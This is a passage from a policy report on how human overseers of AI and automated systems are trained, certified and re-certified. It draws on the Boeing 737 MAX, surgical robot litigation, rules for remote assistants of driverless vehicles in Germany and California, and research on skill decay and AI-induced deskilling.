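The family sued Intuitive, partly over its training. The New York Times reported in 2013, from documents in the case, that Intuitive had originally told regulators it would give surgeons a 70-item exam and three days of practical training. It later cut this to a ten-question online quiz and one day. A jury found for the company in 2013. In 2017, in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, the state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury should have been told that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. The hospital also needed to know the dangers because it decided who could use the robot.

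One operation cannot show that the shorter course was inadequate, and Bildsten had operated on a patient who, by the maker's own advice, was unsuitable for an early case. But the shortened course illustrates what critics of vendor training fear. The ruling also matters to anyone who accepts a vendor's certificate for an AI system, because the employer decides who oversees the system and under what conditions, and so also has to know about its faults.

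Surgeons and educators have since developed an independent course, the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery. Richard Satava, Dimitrios Stefanidis and colleagues published a randomised trial of it in 2020. They set a standard by having 33 experts perform seven exercises, then assigned 123 inexperienced trainees at 12 training centres to one of four groups. Three groups practised the new course, each on different equipment, until they reached the experts' standard. The fourth followed their centres' existing robotic training. Afterwards, all the trainees performed five tasks, such as suturing and cutting, on poultry tissue.

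All four groups improved. Trainees who had used a physical model called the Dome were faster than the comparison group and made fewer errors. Those who had used Intuitive's own simulator were also faster, but did not make significantly fewer errors. Those who had used another company's simulator did not do clearly better than the comparison group on either measure. The trial is good evidence for practising until one reaches a defined standard. It doesn't show that independent training is better than the maker's, because the comparison group took a mixture of local courses. The trial also didn't measure results in patients. Intuitive helped pay to develop the course, and its simulator was one of the two devices that gave clear gains. An outside body can evidently set the standard while the vendor supplies the equipment.

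### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that thousands of pilots already flew. Boeing had added MCAS, software that could push the nose down without pilot input, and let it rely on a single sensor at a time. Wrong sensor readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both crews lost control, and 346 people died.

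Pilots of the previous 737 could qualify for the MAX with a short computer course and no simulator session. Neither the course nor the pilots' manual explained MCAS. Boeing had a financial reason to keep the training short because it had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. The US House transportation committee described this agreement in its 2020 final report. It also found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

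Boeing could not set the training requirement alone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had to approve it, so the MAX is also a case of failed independent assessment. The FAA's training specialists did not know that Boeing had changed MCAS to operate at low speeds, where it could move the tail much further. In a 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those specialists about MCAS. (A jury acquitted one of the two, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022.)

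The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months. It required every MAX pilot to train in a simulator, including on an MCAS activation and on a tail control that moves by itself. Boeing also changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once per event. Nobody can tell how much of the safety improvement comes from the training, but the software change was probably more important, because even a well-trained crew would have had very little time to deal with the original fault.

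Intuitive gave surgeons relevant advice about its surgical robot, but the hospital did not receive all the warnings it needed. Boeing withheld the crucial fact about its airliner from the regulator. In both cases, somebody other than the vendor had the final say over who could operate the machine but lacked information that the vendor had.

### Medical boards and patient outcomes

American doctors can earn certification in their specialty from boards that sell neither drugs nor equipment, which in theory is close to ideal. Researchers have had decades to test whether certified doctors give better care. Lisa Sharp and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2002 and found 33 usable comparisons. Certified doctors had significantly better results in 16 and worse results in 3, while 14 showed no clear difference.

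Most of these comparisons have the same weakness as the studies of voluntary certification discussed earlier. Certified doctors may differ from others in ways other than certification, such as having trained at better hospitals or treating healthier patients, and statistical adjustment helps only with differences that researchers have measured.

Bradley Gray, Jonathan Vandergrift and colleagues reduced this problem in a 2024 study of hospitalists, doctors who treat hospital inpatients. Patients rarely choose their hospitalist because they usually get whoever is on duty. The study covered 6,898 recently trained doctors and about 455,000 hospital stays. Patients whose doctors had exam scores in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of all patients died within that time, so the difference is roughly three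 deaths per 1,000 stays. Supervisors' ratings of the doctors during training did not predict deaths, although in the research on complaints described earlier, similar ratings predicted how patients felt about their treatment.

This study is some of the best evidence that an independent written exam can measure something important. Because it compares high scores with low ones, it does not show what certification itself adds. Several of the researchers also worked for the board that runs the exam. Even so, no AI vendor has comparable evidence, and an AI certifying body would need years of records to produce it.

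The boards have financial interests of their own. Brian Drolet and Vickram Tandon examined the American specialty boards' accounts for 2013 and found that fees from candidates and certified doctors made up about 88% of the boards' $263 million in revenue, which exceeded their spending by $24 million. A body that depends on fees has a reason to keep its exam attractive if candidates can go elsewhere, and to require more exams than patients benefit from if they can't because hospitals insist on the certificate. Certification fees give AI vendors much less reason to do either, because vendors make their money on the product.

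### Independent bodies in AI

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) examines who might certify people in AI assurance, the work of evaluating AI systems and reporting how trustworthy they are, for example through audits. It is a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy organisation, and it draws on interviews with 15 professionals and other experts. Auditors have a different job from overseers, but a body that certifies overseers would face many of the same problems as one that certifies auditors.

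The interviewees agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of managing risk. They disagreed on how much of each, and on who should certify people, and many thought their own organisation was best placed to do it. Several organisations already offer certificates. BABL AI and ForHumanity, for example, train and certify AI auditors under their own programmes, and IAPP sells a course in AI governance and a related certification. None of these organisations has to sell an AI model, but each benefits if more people take its course and pass. Their certification is therefore not independent assessment in the strict sense, which requires the assessor to have no stake in the training either.

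Groves and colleagues also found that certificates may quickly become outdated, because a rigorous scheme takes a long time to develop and both the technology and the law may change before it is ready. An exam broad enough to survive those changes may be a poor measure of competence. A general certificate could do harm if its holder assumes that it covers a specialised field such as finance and wrongly declares a system safe. Experienced people have little reason to take an exam, so holding a certificate could become a sign of inexperience.

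The paper concludes that certification is not a "silver bullet". It recommends separate modules for general and specialised skills, and some way of holding certified people to account for malpractice. Its evidence comes from a small group, some of whom sell certification and so have reason to favour it. That makes their doubts more convincing. One of them said that some existing certificates imply real capability, "but it's hard to know which".

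### ISO/IEC 17024

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024, the standard used to accredit bodies that certify people, requires these bodies to base their schemes on an analysis of the job and to check regularly that their exams are fair, valid and reliable. It doesn't set a pass mark or a minimum level of validity, so two accredited certificates can differ greatly in difficulty.

The 2012 edition treats training and certification within one legal entity as a threat to impartiality, but does not forbid the combination. A certifying body that also trains people must follow several rules:

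- It must identify the risks to its impartiality, and show that its certification work is independent of its training.
- It may not suggest that candidates who buy its training will find certification easier or cheaper.
- It may not insist on its own course if an equivalent one exists elsewhere.
- Its trainers may not examine people they have taught within the past two years, unless it can show that a shorter gap does not compromise impartiality.

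Anthropic sells exams and provides preparation courses but doesn't require candidates to take the courses, which looks compatible with these rules. OpenAI's certification would need more changes, because learners have to finish the course to receive the credential. Accreditation would not remove a vendor's interest in selling its product, but the accreditor would ask how the vendor manages that interest, for example by giving an independent committee control over the pass mark.

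The 2026 revision adds requirements for using and overseeing AI in certification. ANAB's *AI and the Revised ISO/IEC 17024*, an introduction from an American accreditation body, lists scheme development, assessment, remote supervision, complaints and appeals as areas where these requirements may matter. They would be relevant to a role play like OpenAI's, in which software produces the feedback. Certifying bodies should also check the new edition before relying on the training rules above. The previous edition was published fourteen years earlier, which illustrates how slowly formal standards for independent assessment can change.

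### The British roadmap

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered whether to certify AI assurance professionals. It counted more than 524 companies in the British assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024, but noted that third-party firms were a fairly small part of it. Ministers wanted the market to grow to over £18.8 billion by 2035, provided that barriers to AI adoption came down.

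In its roadmap, the government considered certifying or registering professionals, certifying the assurance process, and accrediting assurance firms. It decided to start with the profession, but judged that a certification scheme needed foundations first. It planned to convene a group of interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, followed by a skills framework, and to consider what information assurance firms need from the companies they assess. This order makes sense because an exam needs an agreed list of skills, but it also means that the roadmap created no certificate that an employer could ask for.

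The government that published the roadmap has since left office, and the official website now labels it as a document from that period. The roadmap's standing under the present government is uncertain. Vendors have moved much faster. Anthropic's programme launched after the roadmap appeared in September 2025 and certified its 36,000 consultants within about five months. If independent bodies take several more years to agree on a list of skills, employers may by then be used to treating vendors' certificates as the standard.

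### Mixed arrangements

The most thorough arrangement that could combine the vendor's knowledge with an outsider's independence is for the vendor to provide the training and an independent body to set the exam and the pass mark. Experience in aviation and surgery suggests that this works only if the vendor has to share what it knows about failures. Requiring vendors to offer training has a precedent in German law, which already requires it of driverless vehicle manufacturers for the people who supervise the vehicles.

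The duty to share would have to be specific. The examiner needs incident reports, internal test results, known weaknesses, advance notice of model changes, and a version of the system into which it can inject faults. The "forced error" mode that Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends to providers would meet the last need. There should be a penalty for withholding information, since the crucial fact did not reach the right people even though Boeing's specialists had been in regular contact with the FAA.

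Independent assessment is expensive and has its own risks. The examiner needs good security because it holds a list of faults that the vendor has not yet fixed, which would be valuable to an attacker. The vendor's trainers must not see the exam scenarios, or they will teach candidates little else. The expense is easiest to justify where a late or wrong intervention could kill someone or ruin a family.

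A cheaper option is to use an independent syllabus on the vendor's equipment, as in the robotic surgery trial. An outside body defines the tasks and the standard, and candidates practise on the vendor's simulator until they reach it. The vendor doesn't have to reveal much about its failures, but the exam can then include only faults the outside body knows about. Candidates may therefore still catch fewer errors at work than their exam results suggest.

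Vendors could also keep their exams and apply for accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024. This would be the quickest option because the exams and test centres already exist. It would improve how vendors handle appeals, keep questions secure and separate exams from training. The accreditor would not decide whether the exam was hard enough, so buyers should still ask what share of untrained people pass.

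A fourth arrangement builds on the modules that Groves and colleagues recommend and divides the credential among several issuers. An independent body tests the underlying task, such as judging benefit claims without AI. The vendor tests knowledge of its product, and the employer runs a drill with its own alerts, approval rules and stop controls. When the vendor releases a new version, staff need to repeat only the product module and perhaps the drill. This suits small employers, which can't afford a custom exam. Each issuer may assume that another has tested whether candidates can halt the system, so the employer should check that at least one module requires them to do it. Because the employer assesses its own staff in the drill, it should keep recordings that an outsider can review.

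No AI company currently has to give failure data to a body that certifies overseers. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to describe known risks and limits in the instructions for use, which a deployer could pass on to an examiner. But these instructions are a summary written by the vendor. A large customer can also ask in its purchase contract for a yearly list of serious failures, notice before each change of model, and permission to share both with whoever examines its staff.

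## Rules for the people who supervise driverless vehicles

Germany and California have passed detailed rules for the people who step in when a driverless vehicle gets into difficulty. These are the most developed requirements for any group that intervenes on AI systems, so they are an obvious model for other fields. The rules name specific roles, set entry conditions for each and, in a few places, set time limits. But they leave nearly all the training to the companies that make the vehicles, and only one of them clearly requires a person to handle a simulated fault.

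### Remote assistance and remote driving

Remote assistance is one of two ways people help driverless vehicles from a distance. A person gives the vehicle information or advice while its software continues to drive. For example, a robotaxi stuck behind a delivery van might prompt an assistant to check whether the van is parked, and the assistant might confirm that it is and suggest a way around it. The software may reject the suggestion. An assistant can also give the vehicle a new task or alert it that it needs to stop safely, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing.

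In remote driving, a person does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating in real time. This requires the same judgement of the scene as remote assistance, plus the ability to control a vehicle using slightly delayed video. A remote assistant's job is closer to that of an overseer who reviews individual decisions. A good remote assistant could still be a poor remote driver, so a credential should state which job it covers.

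### The test driver in Tempe, 2018

Companies first put their supervisors in the driver's seat. In March 2018, one of Uber's experimental cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. The employee behind the wheel had been looking at a phone and began to steer less than a second before the car hit her.

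In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, named the employee's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also faulted Uber for supervising its test drivers poorly and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera filmed the driver, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings.

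The employee had completed Uber's training, which a certificate could have recorded. A certificate would not have shown whether the holder would still be watching the road after hours of uneventful driving, but the recordings could have. For jobs that consist mostly of waiting, checks during ordinary shifts are probably better evidence than any exam.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's rules are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance of the federal transport ministry known as the AFGBV. The operator of a driverless vehicle must either appoint a technical supervisor or qualify as one. This person can switch off the autonomous driving function and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle may not carry out on its own authority. Section 14 sets four conditions:

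- a degree or a state-certified technician's diploma in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering;
- successful completion of the manufacturer's training for the vehicle;
- a driving licence of the class that the vehicle requires;
- reliability, which the authorities judge from a certificate of good conduct and driving records. Anyone with more than three penalty points fails this condition.

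The supervisor may delegate work to helpers if the operator agrees. Helpers don't need an engineering qualification, but they must have at least three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year in handling the vehicle and in any important changes to it. Each course ends with a practical exam in which the helpers deal with simulated malfunctions. Helpers also need a driving licence if they approve manoeuvres or drive the vehicle manually.

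The ordinance therefore sets weaker requirements for the supervisor than for the helpers, who are less senior. Helpers must handle simulated malfunctions every year, while the supervisor doesn't have to pass a practical exam or repeat the training at any set interval. A degree in electrical engineering is weak evidence that someone can judge from a camera image whether a vehicle may safely cross a solid line to pass an obstacle, though the drafters may have assumed that engineers need less checking.

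The degree is more relevant to another of the supervisor's duties. When a vehicle has put itself into a "minimal-risk condition", usually by stopping in the safest place it can reach, the supervisor must find out why, and whether the stop was necessary, before letting it continue. If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must drive the vehicle manually until someone repairs it. But if the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the operator must get it off the road at once, and the supervisor investigates afterwards from the recorded data. Knight Capital's technicians needed a similar rule in 2012, to remove the danger before looking for the cause, but did not have one.

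The AFGBV gives operators a strong reason to comply, because the authority must revoke its approval of an operating area if the staff no longer qualify. Before a vehicle may drive in an area, the operator has to declare that its staff meet the conditions and submit their records. It must then report every change of staff without delay, and the authority can check at any time. The EU's AI Act requires nothing like this of organisations that use high-risk systems, which can assign overseers without anyone's approval.

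The practical exam is the most useful part of the ordinance for anyone designing a credential, but the ordinance leaves its content almost entirely open, with no set number of malfunctions, time limit or pass mark. The rule would permit anything from an excellent exam to one in which each helper only has to restart a frozen screen. The manufacturer teaches the course that ends with the exam, so the exam has the usual weaknesses of vendor-run certification. The technical supervisor documents who passed, and may need those same people to fill shifts.

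Germany regulates remote driving separately, under the Road Traffic Remote Control Ordinance (StVFernLV). According to EVMagz, the ordinance took effect on 1 December 2025 as the first legal basis for testing remotely driven vehicles on public roads. Remote driving could be used for car-sharing and taxi services, and remote drivers could also help autonomous vehicles through complicated traffic. An employer who wants one person to both advise vehicles and drive them will have to check both ordinances.

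### California's remote drivers and assistants

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called them the most comprehensive in the United States in its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The staff requirements appear in the rules for test vehicles, and the DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends them to commercial services.

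A remote driver needs an individual permit from the state, so this is a licence in the strict sense. The California DMV's final text requires applicants to have held a valid driving licence for the past three years and to have no more than one violation point. They must not have been at fault in an accident that injured or killed anyone, or been convicted of driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs in the past ten years. The company must also describe how it assesses and reduces fatigue.

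Remote drivers of heavy trucks must also follow the trucking industry's limits on working hours and undergo drug and alcohol testing. As the California State Assembly paper notes, remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit on hours, although a taxi driver in the state may not drive for more than 12 hours in 24 without a break of at least six hours.

A remote assistant must have a valid driving licence and be certified by the company, but needs no permit and no particular driving record. The company must train assistants in how the driving system works, when to escalate a problem and how to use the tools, and it must test their knowledge. It may then certify them for particular types of request, and may assign them only requests of those types. For example, an assistant certified only to answer questions about blocked lanes could not take a request from the scene of a crash without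 further training.

Certifying people by type of request is the best idea in the Californian rules. It makes the credential specific, and inspectors can check it because companies must keep an up-to-date list of who is certified for what. The rules are much vaguer about the assessment, which must allow "sufficient evaluation of a person's readiness to respond". A company might read that as a day of simulator drills or as twenty multiple-choice questions. The state is more specific about test drivers who sit in the vehicle, whose training must include practical experience of recovering from hazardous situations.

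The California DMV originally wanted individual permits for assistants too. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it dropped the plan partly because commenters pointed out that assistants don't drive, while the permit exists to improve oversight of people's driving records. The department also accepted that assistants often change jobs, so requiring a permit for each of them would burden the industry.

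The first reason is fair, because a clean driving record is poor evidence that someone gives good advice, but it supports using a different test, which the state did not create. High turnover is a less convincing reason. It makes permits more expensive, but it also means that many assistants are new at any given time, which is when an outside check would be most useful. For assistants, California has in effect kept the approach of the earlier California Code of Regulations, which relied on manufacturers to train remote operators and certify that the training was sufficient.

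An earlier version of the rule, in the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, would also have required companies to explain how they would deal with a vehicle that had stopped itself, including the response time and the number and location of staff. The adopted rule requires companies to give only the staff's roles and responsibilities.

### Thirty seconds and two minutes

California sets its most precise standards for companies rather than individuals. Since 1 July 2026, a company applying for or renewing a driverless testing permit for vehicles under 10,001 pounds has had to certify that it runs a dedicated telephone line for emergency services. Staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds. The same limit applies when a police officer or firefighter uses the voice link on the vehicle. The company must also have staff who can immobilise the vehicle, move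 it as instructed or let the emergency services move it.

Officials can also send an electronic notice that closes an area to driverless vehicles during an emergency. The company then has two minutes to instruct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The limit applies to sending the instruction, so a vehicle caught in a traffic jam may take much longer to get out.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 illustrates the problem these limits address. Traffic lights failed, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, for a total of at least 53 hours. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets. Waymo has since updated its software to handle dark traffic lights better.

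Under the new rule, the dispatcher on hold should have reached somebody within 30 seconds. The rule sets no time limit for moving the vehicle, so it is less certain that the vehicle would have moved any sooner. Better training for each assistant would probably have made little difference, because so many vehicles got into trouble at once. The legislature had ordered emergency telephone lines in a 2024 law, well before the power cut.

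A city could check the 30-second limit with unannounced calls. If a company answers 59 in a row on time, the city can be 95% confident that it answers at least 95% of such calls on time (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%). But calls made on quiet afternoons are a poor test of how the company would respond during a power cut, so some should coincide with a drill in which dozens of vehicles need help at the same time.

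### What companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In March his office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Markey is a critic of the industry, but much of the report is based on the companies' own letters.

All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Markey was mainly concerned that this hides how autonomous the vehicles are, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the staff. Ten wrong answers in a month would be alarming if assistants had handled 1,000 requests but impressive if they had handled a million. Asking for the figure is reasonable, since the ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires a company that wants to test autonomous vehicles in Germany to submit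 a plan that includes data on how often people approve alternative manoeuvres.

California has stopped collecting "disengagement" reports, which recorded each time a test vehicle left autonomous mode. The state's DMV argued that they mixed serious failures with routine precautions. Companies now report only cases where a test driver had to take over because the system failed. These reports probably measure the vehicle's performance better, but they contain no information about remote assistants.

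Waymo was the only one of the seven with remote staff overseas. Overseas staff made up half of its remote assistance workforce, and Waymo had told a Senate hearing that it had staff in the Philippines. It requires them to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office considers this unsafe because traffic rules differ between countries. California does not forbid this, and the DMV confirmed to the Assembly committee that a foreign licence counts as valid.

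Markey's office is right that a foreign licence doesn't show knowledge of American roads. An American licence isn't strong evidence of skill at this job either, since its holder may have passed the driving test thirty years ago. A short test on American signs, school buses and police hand signals, using images from the company's own cameras, would be a better way to assess staff in either country.

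The companies' figures for one-way delay, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and assistant, varied widely.

| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms for staff in the US, 250 ms for staff abroad |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to staff, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figures |

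Waymo argued that the quality of the network matters more than distance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey replied that Waymo's own delay is two-thirds longer abroad. The reply is fair, but comparing two averages can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of a worse connection.

The extra delay matters more to a remote driver than to an assistant whose vehicle is already waiting. A vehicle at 30 miles per hour covers about 13 metres a second. If the delay is the same in both directions, the vehicle travels 4 metres before a remote driver in the US could affect it, even with instant reactions, and 6.7 metres if the driver is abroad. That difference could put the vehicle in the middle of a pedestrian crossing. The assistant loses only a fifth of a second, which is small compared with the several seconds it may take to understand the scene.

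Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. According to the report, nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Tesla told the senator that its staff can drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, but it did not give a figure for delay. Because its staff can drive remotely, that omission is more worrying than Waymo's figures.

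### The school bus

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its driving system "can also reject" an assistant's suggestions. But the NTSB has investigated a case in which a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus that was picking up pupils with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

Markey asks in his report whether the assistant had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture, but he doesn't answer either question, so the case is not yet evidence against overseas staff. It does show that a vehicle's ability to reject advice is not a complete safeguard. A vehicle requests help when its software has low confidence, which may also be when the software is worst at detecting wrong advice.

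If assistants answer 1,000 requests and get 20 wrong, vehicles that reject 90% of the wrong answers will act on two of them, while vehicles that reject half will act on ten. A company that wants to know its own rejection rate should measure it on the kinds of scene in which its vehicles request help, because easy scenes would make the rate look too high.

The case would also make a good exam scenario. The examiner could show a bus partly hidden by another vehicle, with the stop sign visible for only a moment, and ask whether the way is clear. Candidates should be able to answer that they can't tell and that the vehicle should wait, because an exam that offers only yes or no trains people to guess. The examiner should also include scenes with an ordinary parked bus.

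### Which rules test performance

The table compares what each set of rules requires of an individual.

| Role | Entry conditions | Training | Test of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical supervisor, Germany | Engineering or technician qualification, driving licence, clean record | Manufacturer's course | None specified |
| Helper, Germany | Three years' experience, and a driving licence for some tasks | Manufacturer's course, at least yearly | Practical exam with simulated malfunctions |
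| Remote driver, California | State permit, three years with a driving licence, clean record | Company's course for each type of task | Assessment of the company's choosing |
| Remote assistant, California | Driving licence, which may be foreign | Company's course for each type of request | Assessment of the company's choosing |

Only the rule for German helpers clearly tests performance, though California's assessments could too if a company takes them seriously. The remaining conditions count diplomas, years and penalty points. Regulators presumably like these because they are easy to check and hard to dispute. They may keep out some reckless people, but they give very little indication of how someone will respond when a vehicle needs help at a busy junction.

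A better rule would combine Germany's practical exam with California's certification by type of request, and add time limits, a minimum number of faults and an examiner who doesn't work for the manufacturer. It would apply to the technical supervisor as well as the helpers.

No published evidence appears to show that any of these staff requirements makes driverless vehicles safer. California's are only a few months old. Crash statistics would be a poor way to evaluate such requirements, because software, streets and weather also affect crashes and would probably hide the effect of an assistant's training.

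California is at least collecting some of the right data. Companies must now report each "immobilisation", in which a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. According to the California State Assembly paper, the reports include how long the vehicle stood there, what the company tried first, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's vehicles stopped at once. The paper doesn't list who gave the advice or what that person was certified to do, but companies already have to keep certification records. The DMV can request further information about incidents, so it could ask companies to match those records to the immobilisation reports. If it compared requests of the same type, it could then see whether staff who had passed a practical drill got vehicles moving sooner than staff who had only answered questions.

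Immobilisation reports would still miss mistakes like the one with the school bus, because that vehicle kept moving. To find such mistakes, a company could take a random sample of requests each month and have a second assistant answer them from the same images, without seeing the first answer. If the two answers differed, an expert would decide which was right. This would give the company an error rate for each type of request, and a regulator could require it to publish those rates.

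## Renewing and withdrawing a credential

A certificate is evidence of what its holder could do on exam day, with the version of the AI system that the examiner used. It becomes weaker evidence as the holder loses skill and as the provider changes the system. Psychologists have studied skill loss for more than a century, mostly on tasks unrelated to AI. There is far less research on how model updates affect overseers, so rules for responding to updates have to rely more on reasoning.

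### How quickly unused skills fade

In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues published a meta-analysis of studies in which people were trained, went without practice and were then tested again. Tatel (2023) reproduces the results in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. After six months to a year without practice, people scored 1.03 standard deviations below their level at the end of training, and after more than a year they scored 1.27 below. A loss of one standard deviation takes an average performer to about the 16th percentile of the group's original scores.

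But only 14 of the 178 data points came from gaps of more than six months. The average loss after one to seven days was already 1.01, almost the same as after six months to a year. People probably don't lose that much in a week and then stop, so it is more likely that the studies with short gaps happened to use tasks that are easier to forget.

Tatel repeated the analysis with 457 sources, limited to skills that involve physical movement. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by about 0.06. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a journal article with the same number of sources, estimates that people who don't use a skill lose half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13. After a year without practice, an emergency intervener might therefore still act quickly but press the wrong control. In Tatel's data, people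 who had occasional chances to perform the skill lost accuracy more slowly. These rates are only a rough guide for overseers, because operating a stop control is a skill of this type but recognising a wrong benefit decision is mostly not.

Resuscitation resembles an emergency stop more closely, because it is rare and urgent and follows a set procedure. Smith (1999), in *Evaluation of Staff's Retention of BCLS and ACLS Skills*, tested nurses at an American army hospital who had taken a resuscitation course within the previous 10½ months. On the first test, 71% could not perform basic resuscitation to the required standard. Smith retrained the nurses and tested them again after a randomly assigned delay of 3, 6, 9 or 12 months.

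| Time since retraining | Passed basic resuscitation | Passed advanced resuscitation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 63% | 30% |
| 12 months | 58% | 14.3% |

Only 51 nurses completed the advanced part, so each of those percentages is based on about a dozen people. Even so, most of the failures had appeared by the third month, long before a yearly renewal would have revealed them.

Other groups did no better. In *Retention of first aid and basic life support skills*, de Ruijter, Biersteker and colleagues (2014) retested medical students who had passed a compulsory course. 2% passed both the first aid and the life support tests after one year, and 5% passed both after two years. *First aid skill retention of first responders within the workplace* reports that some skills had faded to a questionable level within 30 days, although workplace first aiders renew their certificates every two years.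 *Emergency training in medical practices and resuscitation quality* reports that European guidelines also recommend retraining every two years, but that nobody has established the best interval.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

Most of this research is about people who stop doing a task. Overseers usually keep doing the task, but an AI system does part of it. The best-known study of this situation, published by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in 2025, examined the records of endoscopists in Poland. They search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software helps by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

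The study described in *Augmentation or erosion?* covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres and counted only colonoscopies done without AI. The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI software, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards. This is a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

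Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Another expert quoted there says the endoscopy department went through major changes during the study.

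The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives the detection rate with AI switched on as 25.3%, which is also below the original 28.4%. Both rates could be lower because of a heavier workload or a change in patients, or because doctors had begun to wait for the software's prompts. Budzyń and colleagues replied to critics that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

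The main follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), came from Norway and followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
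|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a small lasting loss but not one as large as the Polish estimate. The result for the inexperienced doctors is less certain, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase and the mix of patients had changed.

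Both studies could be right, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. The Polish situation matters more for a credential, since an overseer whose AI system fails one afternoon will have been relying on it that morning.

### Bainbridge's argument and the replies to it

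*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) predicted this kind of problem for operators of industrial plants. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people remember knowledge better if they use it often, so an experienced operator who only monitors may become an inexperienced one. The operator also has to take over just when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation.

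The first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *The oversight paradox* applies the same argument to AI. One example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gets worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. This is plausible, but the piece gives no measurements of lawyers. The argument also applies less well to overseers whose systems fail often, because the failures give them practice. Bainbridge made the same exception for plants with frequent alarms.

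Bainbridge's first remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter responding to the Polish study, likewise recommends scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. It also recommends that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, because a good combined result could hide a decline in what the doctors can do alone.

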